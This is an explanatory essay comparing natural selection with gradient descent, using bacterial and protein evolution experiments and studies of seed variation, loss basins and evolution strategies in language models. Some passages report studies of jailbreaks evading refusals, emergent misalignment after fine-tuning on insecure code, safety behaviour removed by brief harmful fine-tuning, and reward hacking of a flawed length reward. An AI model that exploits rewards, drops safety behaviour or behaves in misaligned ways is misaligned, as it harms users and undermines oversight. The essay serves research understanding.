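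Gould never defined contingency exactly. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, find two meanings in his work. One is that identical starting points can lead to different outcomes, and the other is that an outcome depends on the particular events that came before it. Epistasis, in which one mutation changes the effect of another, can produce the second kind. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* points out that without epistasis, later mutations would not depend on earlier ones.

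### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single clone and put each in the same low-glucose broth. Every day his laboratory moves a hundredth of each population to fresh broth, and every 500 generations it freezes a sample that it can later revive. By 2018, the populations had passed 65,000 generations.

All twelve populations became much fitter, grew faster and had larger cells. Many of the same genes mutated in different populations, though rarely at the same DNA letter. Most populations reached very similar fitness on glucose, but their fitness on other foods varied considerably. The networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained with different seeds showed much the same pattern, performing similarly on the standard test data but differently on other tests.

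The broth also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot live on when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population began living on it, and its numbers rose several-fold. A duplication had switched on a silent gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that no further citrate users had arisen in the experiment in the 20 years since.

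The change may have required one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or it may have required earlier mutations first. If the mutation was merely rare, clones from every point in the population's history should have the same small chance of evolving citrate use again, whereas if earlier mutations were needed, later clones should have a better chance. In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski revived clones from 16 points in that history and replayed the population's evolution thousands of times. Only clones from generation 20,000 or later evolved citrate use again.

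In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) examined what the earlier mutations had done, and Blount and colleagues summarise the findings. Citrate use would have been slightly helpful to the original bacteria, but in the early generations, mutations that improved growth on glucose were spreading so fast that a rare citrate user could not compete. Those mutations also made citrate use harmful. Further mutations, between generations 10,000 and 29,000, made it slightly helpful again. By then the competition had slowed, so weak citrate users survived long enough to improve.

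This is sign epistasis over 30,000 generations, and a strong example of an outcome that depended on history. The outcome also depended on what the experimenters were selecting for. Other researchers have since obtained new citrate users from *E. coli*, though only by prolonged, intense selection for that ability. Selecting for a trait may make it appear much more reliably than it would by luck.

Selection can also erase the effects of history. Michael Travisano and colleagues took a clone from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations, founded three new populations from each, and replaced the glucose with maltose, another sugar. At first, the clones differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, but after 1,000 generations, the new populations' fitness had largely converged.

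Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies and found that fitness usually evolves in a similar way in every population, traits less so, and exact mutations least of all. Populations also converge less if they have been apart for longer or lived in more different conditions. Woodpeckers dig grubs out of dead wood with their beaks, for example, while the aye-aye, a lemur, uses its fingers.

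### Ancient proteins, evolved again

Joseph Thornton's research group studies contingency further back in time by inferring the sequences of extinct proteins from those of their living descendants, then making the extinct proteins in the laboratory. In 2021, Victoria Xie, Thornton and colleagues reported using a series of reconstructed ancestors of proteins that help control cell death. They evolved each ancestor several times under the same selection to change which other proteins it binds.

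Populations that started from the same ancestor often acquired different mutations, because several sets of mutations could work. Populations that started from distantly related ancestors shared almost no mutations, because the changes separating those ancestors had altered which sets would work. So chance mattered at every starting point, but history mattered more over long periods.

Starting points also affect which functions can readily evolve. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a study of ancient DNA-binding proteins in which researchers tested every combination of amino acids at the sites that had changed. Some functions were far more likely to appear than others, and the accessible ones differed greatly between starting sequences. The review also reports that when the fluorescent proteins evolved from yellow to green, populations without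 hidden mutations tended to evolve the same few solutions. Populations with hidden mutations, which had made no difference at the time, ended up with different solutions, so their later evolution was less predictable.

Most of Papkou and colleagues' simulated bacteria similarly reached a high peak, and which one they reached depended on chance. But the experimenters held the behaviour of many of these proteins fixed, so differences in the proteins' mutations are weak evidence for the evolution argument.

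### The same network, trained again

In a classic machine learning experiment from 2020, Tom McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same sentence pairs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

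All of those runs began from the same pretrained model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared runs that repeated the whole of training, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs differed in their starting weights and in how the training text was divided into batches. Models of the same size generally reached similar accuracy. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both at the largest size, and in both the loss had suddenly jumped during training.

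The models were also similar internally. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict linguistic features, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from each model's internal activity. How much information the classifiers could extract, and how easily, varied little between seeds.

Individual answers varied more. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement. By the end of training it was about 0.5. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, two models will agree by chance 25% of the time. A κ of 0.5 then means that they agree on

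0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5%

of questions. These are small models that often get questions wrong, so some of the disagreement is probably guesswork.

Agreement had been higher early in training, at about 0.7, and it fell as the models improved. Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar fall for next-word predictions, and note that the models became less like one another while each became more like the text. Both can happen at once. Suppose the correct probability of some word is 0.5 and two models both put it at 0.1. If one moves to 0.3 and the other to 0.7, each has halved its error, but they no longer agree.

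None of this measures whether a model behaves well. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that a model's pretraining run affects which jailbreaks get past its refusals far more than its data does. It also reports that repeating a run from the same seed on different hardware produces a model hardly more like the original than a new seed would.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, measured how emergent misalignment varies by seed. They fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds each. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. These are the numbers of points by which the insecure version scored worse:

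| Model | Weights (billions) | One seed | Other seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models showed no significant effect with either seed. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only two of the twelve models become misaligned consistently. That is fair by their definition, but it makes the seed's influence look more all-or-nothing than it is, since Llama's 0.99 did not count and Qwen3-235B's 1.02 did. With only two seeds the evidence is limited, but the seed seems to change how strong the effect is. Whether there is much of an effect at all seems to depend more on the model.

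An average score can also hide differences. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

Some apparent accidents of fine-tuning may have been settled earlier. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found that a model's internal activity on a question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This fits the result on refusals and Frankle's finding that copies of a network that separate early in training end up with a barrier between them. In networks, as in Lenski's bacteria, early events seem to affect what later training does. But with a network, a developer can inspect the early state before continuing.

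### A receptor that could not go back

An accidental outcome is not necessarily permanent. *An epistatic ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution* (Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton, 2009) provides the best-known evidence that evolution can block its own reversal. The glucocorticoid receptor is a protein that switches genes on when it binds the stress hormone cortisol. More than 400 million years ago, its ancestor also responded to two other hormones, more strongly than to cortisol. Over about 40 million years, the receptor acquired 37 amino acid changes and came to respond to cortisol alone.

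Seven of those changes were enough to produce the new preference in the old receptor. Two of them caused most of the shift by moving a coil in the protein, called helix 7, so that it could form a new bond with cortisol. Bridgham and colleagues therefore expected that undoing the seven changes in the later receptor would restore the old response, but the receptor stopped responding to any hormone.

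The reason was five further mutations, which had slightly improved the cortisol-specific receptor or made no difference to it, but had also removed the supports that held helix 7 in its old position. When the researchers undid these five as well, the receptor again responded to all three hormones. Undoing only these five did nothing to restore the old response and usually made the receptor worse.

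A landscape with two genes shows the trap. Let X stand for the mutations that moved the helix and W for the later five, with small letters for the original versions, and give them these invented fitness values:

| Genotype | Fitness when selection favours the new response | Fitness when selection favours the old response |
|---|---|---|
| xw (ancestor) | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Xw | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| XW (descendant) | 1.2 | 0.9 |
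| xW | 0.5 | 0.5 |

While selection favours the new response, each step from xw to Xw to XW raises fitness. If the environment then changes back, XW is a local peak, because either single step away from it lowers fitness. The ancestor's genotype, xw, is the fittest of the four, but it is two steps away.

Bridgham and colleagues tested only the direct route back, and other mutations might open a longer one. They expect simple changes, involving one mutation or several whose effects add up, to be easy to reverse. They also recognise that selection might restore the old function, a response to the lost hormones, through a new mechanism that doesn't require moving helix 7 back. This matters a great deal for the evolution argument, because someone who wants to correct a system's behaviour does not need to recover its earlier structure.

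### How far trained weights can move

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, studied how far a language model's weights can move before it loses what it has learned. They added random noise to the weights of several models with about seven or eight billion weights each, then tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety, meaning whether the model refuses harmful requests. The scores hardly changed until the noise reached a certain level, then collapsed. They call the region of steady scores a basin, and find that larger models have larger basins.

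Biologists use "basin" differently. Srivastava and colleagues define a peak's adaptive basin as all the genotypes from which an uphill path leads to that peak. These basins can overlap, and a population in the overlap may reach either peak. A basin in Chen's sense shows how much disturbance a trained model withstands, but not where further training will take it.

The direction of the disturbance makes an enormous difference. In a model with seven billion weights, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight moves the model a total distance of about

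0.01 × √(7 × 10⁹) ≈ 840.

Random noise typically moves the model only 0.01 along any one direction chosen in advance, so it almost never goes far in a harmful direction. But when Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction, even a very short move along it destroyed all the abilities they tested.

Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. The direction of one official update to the Qwen model was about as safe as a random direction. Training on a general set of instructions narrowed the basin. Ten steps of training on harmful requests and answers made safety collapse but left knowledge, mathematics and coding intact.

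The basin's floor is flat partly because the researchers scored each answer as right or wrong. A model whose confidence in the right answer drops from 90% to 60% may still give that answer, so its score can stay the same. When they used the models' probabilities instead, the surface was smooth. They argue that the scoring doesn't fully explain the basin, because models inside it often reworded their solutions and still reached the right answer.

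The comparison with the receptor weakens the claim that outcomes last. Selection for the old response could not have returned the receptor directly to its earlier form, whereas a few steps of training in a well-chosen direction removed a model's safety behaviour. If unwanted dispositions are as fragile as this wanted one, developers should often be able to train them away. They should also worry about how easily training can remove the good ones.

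### Replaced or covered up?

Training can remove a behaviour without removing whatever produces it. In the network with loss (ab − 1)², let the output ab be the strength of some disposition, and suppose that later training has reduced it to 0.0025. Training might have done this by cutting a to 0.0025 and leaving b at 1, or by cutting both weights to 0.05. The two networks behave identically. Suppose both are then trained towards an output of 1 again, with the same multiplier of 0.1 as before. The network that kept b at 1 reaches half strength in 3 steps, because the earlier training had suppressed the disposition but left in place part of what produced it. The other network needs 16 steps, because it starts close to the saddle, where both slopes are small.

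A quick return is thus a sign that something survived. In 2024, Jiaming Ji and colleagues fine-tuned language models towards one behaviour and then briefly towards the opposite. The first behaviour declined rapidly until the models were near their pretrained state, then more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. This suggests that fine-tuning often leaves the results of pretraining in place, much as fine-tuning left Lubana and colleagues' networks reliant on the planted boxes.

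The evidence on emergent misalignment is less clear. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but this effect turned out to depend on surface features of the training data. After evening out those features, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. These cycles don't resemble a ratchet, because each change could be reversed. But we would also expect to be able to bring misalignment back if realignment had only hidden it.

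Schreiber and Goldstein mention a method that reduces emergent misalignment by changing the training data. The unwanted behaviour remains latent, and targeted prompts can bring much of it back. This leaves a weaker worry about lasting outcomes: the landscape rarely seems to prevent a language model from behaving differently, but the earlier disposition may still be easy to restore after the behaviour changes.

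### Reruns, branches and saved copies

Lenski can thaw bacteria frozen in 1995 and let them evolve again, but nobody can do this with our ancestors, so we don't know how often creatures like us would end up with desires like ours. The bacterial experiments suggest that populations reliably become fitter under selection, but that how they do so is much less repeatable. Human appetites are a means to reproduction, so they could well be accidents of history. But that is a guess from bacteria and proteins. The CoinRun agents learned to run right with every random seed, which shows that a proxy can also be the usual result.

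AI developers can routinely do what Lenski does. They can train again from a new seed, branch a run and treat the copies differently, or restore a saved copy from before something went wrong. If a fault appears by chance in 30% of runs, the probability that at least one of three independent runs is free of it is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. More runs will not help if the fault appears in every run. Repeating the pretraining of a very large model is expensive, so branching late or restoring a saved copy is more practical.

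Schreiber and Goldstein tested restoration by saving copies of the model throughout fine-tuning. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last copy without significant misalignment had, on average, already learned 93% of the coding task. For DeepSeek-V3.1 with one seed, that copy came from step 8 of 40.

All of this depends on being able to tell which saved copies are good. When the researchers tested the saved copies with adversarial prompts, the DeepSeek-V3.1 copy did about as well as the version trained on secure code. The Qwen3-235B copy, which had looked just as sound on the ordinary test, behaved like the fully misaligned model.

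## Do natural selection and gradient descent move in the same way?

Where a search ends depends on its starting point, on chance, and on the rule by which it moves. Two searches can start from the same point on the same landscape and reach different solutions because one moves more easily in some directions than the other does. Yudkowsky holds that the same dynamic governs natural selection and gradient descent, so it matters how similarly they move.

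### The direction of a step

Selection can change only traits that vary between individuals and pass to their offspring. In 1979, the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande put this into an equation. If z̄ is the list of average trait values in a population, its change in one generation is

Δz̄ = Gβ.

Here β is the fitness gradient, the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness with respect to each average trait. G is a matrix of heritable variation. Its diagonal entries measure how much each trait varies genetically, and its other entries measure how much the inherited values of two traits vary together. The equation assumes these inherited values follow a bell curve.

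Suppose two traits have the same slope, 0.1, but the first has a hundred times the variance of the second, so G = diag(1, 0.01). The steepest direction lies halfway between the two axes. The population changes by 0.1 in the first trait and 0.001 in the second, so its path lies about 44 degrees away from the steepest direction. A trait can even move against selection if it is correlated with another. If both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.8 and the slopes are 0.1 and −0.05, the changes are 0.06 and 0.03, so the second trait increases although selection favours a decrease.

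Plain gradient descent multiplies every slope by the same number, which corresponds to a G with equal entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Many developers instead use optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight, so their training also departs from the steepest direction.

On a smooth hill with one peak, the bend only changes the route, provided there is some heritable variation in every direction. It matters more when there are many equally good solutions, because it can change which one the search reaches. In the door example, with loss (u + 3v − 1)², gradient descent from zero stopped at u = 0.1 and v = 0.3, a network that mostly recognises redness. If G = diag(1, 0.01) multiplies the slopes, u moves about 33 times as far as v, and the search stops near u = 0.92 and v = 0.03. That network outputs 0.92 for a blue door and only 0.08 for a red object that is not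 a door. The two networks behave in nearly opposite ways, even though the surface and the starting point are the same.

### Mutation and selection as a noisy gradient step

A lineage with only one parent at a time can also follow the slope on average. Suppose that a parent splits into a perfect copy and a slightly mutated one, and that only one of them has descendants. The mutant's chance of winning rises with its fitness advantage. Suppose also that fitness rises towards the east, and that mutations lead one small step east, west, north or south with equal probability. Say mutants to the east win 60% of the time, those to the west 40%, and the others 50%. Of the mutants that win, 30% went east, 20% went west, and 25% each went north and south. Most steps do not lead uphill, but the average step points due east, along the gradient, because north and south cancel out and more steps go east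 than west.

The same cancellation works in any number of dimensions. For a tiny mutation m and a fitness gradient g, the chance of winning is roughly ½ + c(m·g), where c measures the strength of selection. The opposite mutation, −m, is equally likely to occur and wins with probability ½ − c(m·g). Together they contribute 2c(m·g)m to the average step, and averaging this over all directions leaves a multiple of g. The derivation needs six assumptions, none of which is wholly true of living things:

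| Assumption | Living populations |
|---|---|
| Each genome has a fixed fitness | Environments and competitors change |
| The genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers | DNA has discrete letters, and genomes gain and lose them |
| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | Some changes are much more common than others |
| Mutations are vanishingly small | Some have large effects |
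| One parent's copy competes with one mutant | Many variants compete at once |
| Genomes never mix | Sex and gene transfer mix them |

Some of these assumptions can be dropped. If mutations are so rare that each one spreads or disappears before the next arrives, the argument also holds for a large population. If mutations are more likely in some directions, the average step still tends uphill but is biased towards those directions, as it is with Lande's G.

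A more serious objection is that the noise in SGD comes from the choice of examples, so it has a structure that random mutations lack. Suppose random errors are added to the correct answers in the door example. Both slopes are multiples of the same error, so each noisy step changes v three times as much as u. These steps move the network across the valley of zero loss, never along it. But mutations along the valley leave the loss unchanged and survive half the time. A network evolving by mutation would therefore wander between recognising doors and recognising redness, while SGD would stay near the place where it entered the valley.

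The step lengths also differ, since they depend on how selection responds to a fitness difference. This seems minor, because optimizers commonly change the step length too. The objection about noise shows that selection is not exactly equivalent to SGD, but it does not affect the result about the average direction.

### Small networks trained by mutation

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a similar result for neural networks and tested it. Their procedure adds a random number with variance σ² to every weight. It keeps the change if the loss falls, and if the loss rises by ΔL it keeps the change with probability e^(−kΔL), where a larger k makes selection stricter. For small mutations, the average change in a weight per step is

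−(kσ²/2) × the slope of the loss for that weight.

If some weights mutate more than others, each weight has its own σ², and the result is Lande's equation with a diagonal G. If the procedure rejects every change that raises the loss, the average movement still points downhill, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the loss is.

In one test, a network with 90 weights learned to reproduce a sine wave. The average of 1,000 mutation runs closely followed gradient descent from the same start. The same was true of the average of 100 runs in a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights. The match was worse with larger mutations. In another test, which sometimes accepted harmful changes, single runs looked little like gradient descent, even though their average followed it.

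This is a strong result about averages, but human evolution was a single run, and an average of many runs can be unlike any of them. For example, if many runs start near the saddle of the loss (ab − 1)², about half will go to the branch around (1, 1) and half to the branch around (−1, −1). Each run ends with almost no loss, but the average of their positions stays near (0, 0), where the loss is 1.

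*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) studies a procedure that tries several random changes and keeps the best. The paper proves that the procedure's step approaches SGD's as the number of tries goes to infinity and the steps shrink, provided that the surface is smooth and not flat. This limit is very far from practice because, by the paper's formula, a random direction in 100 dimensions has less than a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of lying within 30 degrees of the gradient.

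They suggest that a search doesn't need to come so close, because SGD's own steps vary widely in direction. In a network learning to recognise handwritten digits, steps computed from different batches of four examples were typically about 80 degrees apart. Many directions therefore lead to progress. With only 20 tries per step, their procedure trained a network of 9,854 weights to over 60% accuracy in 800 steps. That is well above the 10% expected from guessing, but poor for this task.

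Kucharavy and colleagues also found that pairs of helpful random changes were about as close to perpendicular as any random pair, and concluded that combining them was probably undesirable. That does not follow for small changes, because if two small perpendicular changes each lower the loss, making both lowers it by roughly the sum. Recent work on language models relies on this additive effect.

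### Language models trained by evolution strategies

An evolution strategy makes many randomly altered copies of a network, scores them, and combines the alterations in proportion to their scores. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used it to fine-tune all the weights of language models with up to eight billion of them. Each update is

θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

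where εᵢ is the random alteration to copy i and Zᵢ is that copy's reward, rescaled so that the average is zero. Earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 copies or more, but Qiu and colleagues needed only 30.

They compared the method with GRPO, a standard gradient-based form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the better ones more likely. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, the accuracy of one model with three billion weights rose from 10.0% to 60.5% with the evolution strategy and to 32.5% with GRPO. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons on smaller models, usually by less than five points. So it is unclear which method scores better, but evolution by random alteration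 clearly works at this scale.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, come closest to testing whether the two rules of motion lead to the same place. They trained a four-billion-weight model on four tasks in turn with each method. The methods reached similar accuracy on individual tasks, but the weights had moved about 90 times as far with the evolution strategy, in a direction almost perpendicular to GRPO's. After all four tasks, the models compared as follows:

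| | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the original weights | 173.0 | 1.84 |
| Weights that barely changed | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| General knowledge test (77.5% before training) | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Instruction-following test (79.7% before training) | 81.9% | 78.4% |

Nearly all the extra distance is a random walk. If the loss were level in every direction, the expected squared distance after T steps in d dimensions would be α²Td/N. With α = 0.00075, 30 copies, four billion weights and 100 steps, this gives a distance of

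√(0.00075² × 100 × 4 × 10⁹ / 30) ≈ 87.

The measured distance after the first task was 87.3. The model still learns because the small part of each step that follows the gradient adds up, while the rest mostly cancels or leads in directions that hardly affect the task. The straight line between the two trained models has no significant barrier. This is the wandering along a valley that distinguishes mutation from SGD in the door example. The table suggests that it can affect abilities outside the task, though these side effects varied a lot between random seeds.

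Researchers disagree about how harmful the wandering is. Abdi and colleagues found that a model's score on an older test kept falling after the model had stopped improving on the new task, and they attributed this to large, widespread changes to its weights. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that only a small share of the changes, mostly the larger ones, contributed to the improvement. Most other abilities survived with suitable settings, so Ba, Zheng and colleagues attributed such losses to overfitting to small training sets.

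Ba and colleagues also found a difference in the variety of answers. On average, GRPO improved accuracy on a single attempt more than the evolution strategy did, but the evolution strategy did better when the model had 16 or 32 attempts to get a problem right. A model that always solves 60% of problems and never solves the others still scores 60% with 32 attempts, while a model with a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt scores about 97%. In their easier setting, GRPO left models worse than before training at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons.

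For the evolution argument, the most interesting difference may be in how the methods exploit a flawed reward. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for answers of the right length. With little or no penalty for departing from the original model, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Those trained with the evolution strategy did not, even with no penalty. Their explanation is that the evolution strategy optimizes reward across many altered versions of the network, so a trick that works only at one precise setting of the weights scores badly. They have not tested that explanation directly, and even if it is right, the strategy would not protect against a trick that works across all those versions.

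Newer methods restrict the random alterations so that they take less computation. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduces one called EGGROLL, which builds each alteration from two thin matrices. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, prove that when the reward is a quadratic function of the weights, EGGROLL's average step still follows the gradient exactly. Each alteration comes from a very narrow set, but across many alterations every weight varies equally and independently of the others, so G, in Lande's terms, is still even in all directions.

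However, no natural population moves quite like this. An evolution strategy merges all its copies into one new network and moves away from alterations that scored below average. In nature, an organism's failure to reproduce doesn't produce the opposite mutation in the rest of the population.

### Chance, mixing and splitting in real populations

In a finite population, chance changes in how common a mutation is, which biologists call genetic drift, can outweigh its effect on fitness. A new mutation that increases fitness by 1% has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population, because its first few carriers may die or have no offspring for unrelated reasons. If the advantage is much smaller than one divided by the population size, the mutation is hardly more likely to spread than a neutral one. Gradient descent has no such threshold, since a gentle slope still produces a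 small step in the right direction, although noise from small batches can hide its effect for a while.

Luck also affects which uphill path a population takes. In Kaznatcheev's model, the population always moves to the fittest neighbour, which is the closest equivalent of steepest descent. Srivastava and colleagues contrast this with a random adaptive walk, in which the population may move to any fitter neighbour. A real population depends on whichever beneficial mutations happen to arise and survive.

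Sex adds recombination, which mixes the genomes of two parents. Recombination can bring together beneficial mutations that arose in different individuals, much as an evolution strategy combines useful alterations from different copies. But it also breaks up good combinations. In the two-gene example, when a rare 11 mates with a 00, half the offspring on average are 10 or 01, which are less fit than either parent. Selection in a sexual population therefore favours alleles that do well on average when combined with many different alleles of other genes.

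A population can also split if its members are on opposite sides of a saddle, because the two groups will move apart. If hybrids between them do badly, the groups might eventually become separate species. Critics of the mathematical comparison think a realistic population would soon split this way and look like many gradient-descent runs instead of one. Defenders reply that enough interbreeding prevents the split, and that an ordinary training run follows a single network anyway. The critics are right about populations that stop interbreeding. But splitting seems less important for human motives, because our ancestors mostly kept interbreeding within their own species.

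### When the landscape moves

Changes in the environment or in the population itself can raise or lower the fitness landscape, which we have so far treated as fixed. Biologists call fitness frequency-dependent when it depends on how common each type is.

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala takes a textbook example in which some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. Suppose a bush has fitness 3 − 2p and a tree has fitness 4 − 2p, where p is the share of trees. A tree is always fitter than a bush, so trees take over. But mean fitness is 3 − p, so it falls from 3 to 2 as they spread, and the trees end up spending energy on trunks that no longer give them an advantage. Selection moves the population downhill even though it favours the fitter type at every step. Wright's formula excludes this case because it assumes that relative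 fitness stays constant.

Sometimes there is no peak. In another of the textbook's examples, bacteria kill their competitors with a poison and make an antidote to it. Once all the survivors have the antidote, those that stop making the poison save energy and take over. The antidote is then wasteful too, so bacteria without it spread until the poison works again.

When a model trains on a fixed set of examples, by contrast, the loss of each weight setting stays the same. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception. An agent's behaviour determines which situations it meets, so its data change as it learns. But if the environment and the reward stay fixed, the average reward of each weight setting does too.

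Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, resembles the bacteria much more closely. A tactic that beats weak opponents stops working when they learn to defend against it. Suppose one player adjusts x to raise xy, while the other adjusts y to lower it. If both follow their own slopes simultaneously with multiplier η, then x changes by ηy and y by −ηx, and each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η². The players spiral outwards forever, although each moves in the direction that improves its own score.

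Learned reward models are an intermediate case. Developers often train a second network to predict which answers people prefer, then use its predictions as the reward. The landscape stays fixed as long as the reward model does, even if the highest rewards go to answers people don't prefer. When developers retrain the reward model on the system's latest answers, the landscape changes in response to how the system has changed.

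### Was genetic fitness the target?

Sotala uses these changes to dispute the first premise of the evolution argument, that selection optimised humans for genetic fitness. He argues that selection favours particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. He imagines a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. The breeder lets all 36 moths with two "light" alleles breed, 36 of the 48 with one, and 8 of the 16 with none. If each contributes 100 reproductive cells, the light allele goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark allele goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. Like Simplicia's dairy farmer, the breeder is selecting for a trait, not for fitness, and the arithmetic would be the same if birds did the selecting.

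But the colour that birds select for can change. In English cities, factory soot made dark moths harder for birds to see, and cleaner air later favoured light moths again. An engineer who trains a network to classify pictures keeps the target constant. Sotala therefore thinks AI systems are more likely than humans to keep doing what they were selected for, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from analogies.

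Sotala also argues that humans have kept the desires that selection gave them. Sex alone was never enough to produce surviving children, since babies die without care. Fieldworkers studying one South American foraging society recorded 54 infanticides among 141 births. People have always weighed children against other things, and most still want them.

The main respondent below Sotala's essay accepts most of these facts but not the conclusion. He or she compares shifting selection to self-play, where a tactic that a Go program learns early may later become useless. The respondent also points out that moth colours are "not drawn from a hat". A breeder picks a colour and arranges for it to succeed, whereas in nature a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction therefore describe the target better than any one colour does. The evolution argument also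 never required new desires to appear, only that old ones would have different consequences in new conditions.

Sotala answers that a Go program always gets its reward for winning, while the bacteria face selection for exactly opposite traits at different times. Sotala accepts a weaker version of the argument, that a behaviour can persist after it stops serving the purpose for which it evolved. Sotala rejects a stronger version, that human history gives us strong reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart from its intended goal almost beyond recognition. The replier thinks the weaker version is enough to make the case for misaligned goals.

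The reply seems right about what selection favoured, and Sotala seems right that the human record doesn't establish the stronger version. But it is doubtful that a constant target makes the learned goal more reliable. A changing environment can expose a proxy, just as blue doors expose a network that recognises redness, so a constant environment may leave the proxy undetected. CoinRun rewarded agents for reaching the coin throughout training, but they still learned to run to the right.

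## Is a genome the right thing to compare with a network's weights?

So far, we have compared a genome with a network's weights, because natural selection changes genomes and gradient descent changes weights. But weights hold what a network has learned, while a genome is in place before a person learns anything. A newborn has a brain that can learn and built-in rewards that influence what it will learn to want, but it doesn't yet want a career, a particular partner or a bowl of ice cream. If goals form mainly during life, evolution was searching over something like training set-ups, and the process that corresponds to gradient descent is the learning in each person's brain.

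*Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), a question on the forum LessWrong, lists three things selection can change: the brain's layout, its starting state, and the rule by which experience alters its connections. In machine learning, engineers choose the equivalents of all three, usually with gradient descent as the rule.

### The genome as training code

Quintin Pope set out this objection in two essays of 2023, one of which won first prize in the foundation Open Philanthropy's Worldviews contest. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he divides any learning system into three levels:

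| What the level does | In a person | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning | genome | training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | connections between neurons | weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | activity of neurons | activations, the numbers a network computes for one input |

Training code specifies how a network's parts connect, how to compute the loss and how to change the weights in response. The genome specifies much the same things for the brain, including which experiences count as rewarding. It also sets up a few behaviours directly, such as the heartbeat and probably the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. Pope thinks people's values form during life, but he doesn't think the mind starts as a blank slate, since the reward circuits strongly affect what people come to value.

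In the evolution argument, humans are a system that was trained in the ancestral environment and then placed in the modern one. Pope objects that nobody alive today learned anything in the ancestral environment. Selection passed on genomes, and each person then learned from scratch in modern conditions. Comparing ancestral humans with modern ones is therefore like comparing two training runs that used the same code but different data. The results of two such runs will usually differ more than a single trained network's behavior does when its inputs change, so Pope thinks the human example makes AI look less predictable than it is.

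Ice cream illustrates the difference. Selection left us with brains that find sugar, fat and salt rewarding. When a person today tries ice cream, their reward circuits respond and they become keener to eat it again. Companies profit from foods with this effect, so they make more of them. The person wants ice cream because their own learning rewarded eating it, so this isn't a case of a finished system meeting something new and pursuing a goal that its learning never rewarded. Pope advises developers not to reward an AI for bad actions, but he admits that this isn't easy, because they often use learned reward models whose exact behaviour they don't know.

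The door example can show the difference between the two kinds of failure. Suppose that genes make redness rewarding, and that for thousands of years every door is red. A child then grows up among blue doors and red balls. The reward follows redness, so the child's learning settles at u = 0 and v = 1/3. The child has learned correctly from the reward, and the fault lies in the reward itself. In the original example, the trainer rewarded the right answers, but the training data didn't show whether doors or redness mattered, and the network was shown a blue door only after training. The evolution argument needs cases like the original one, but ice cream is a case like the child's.

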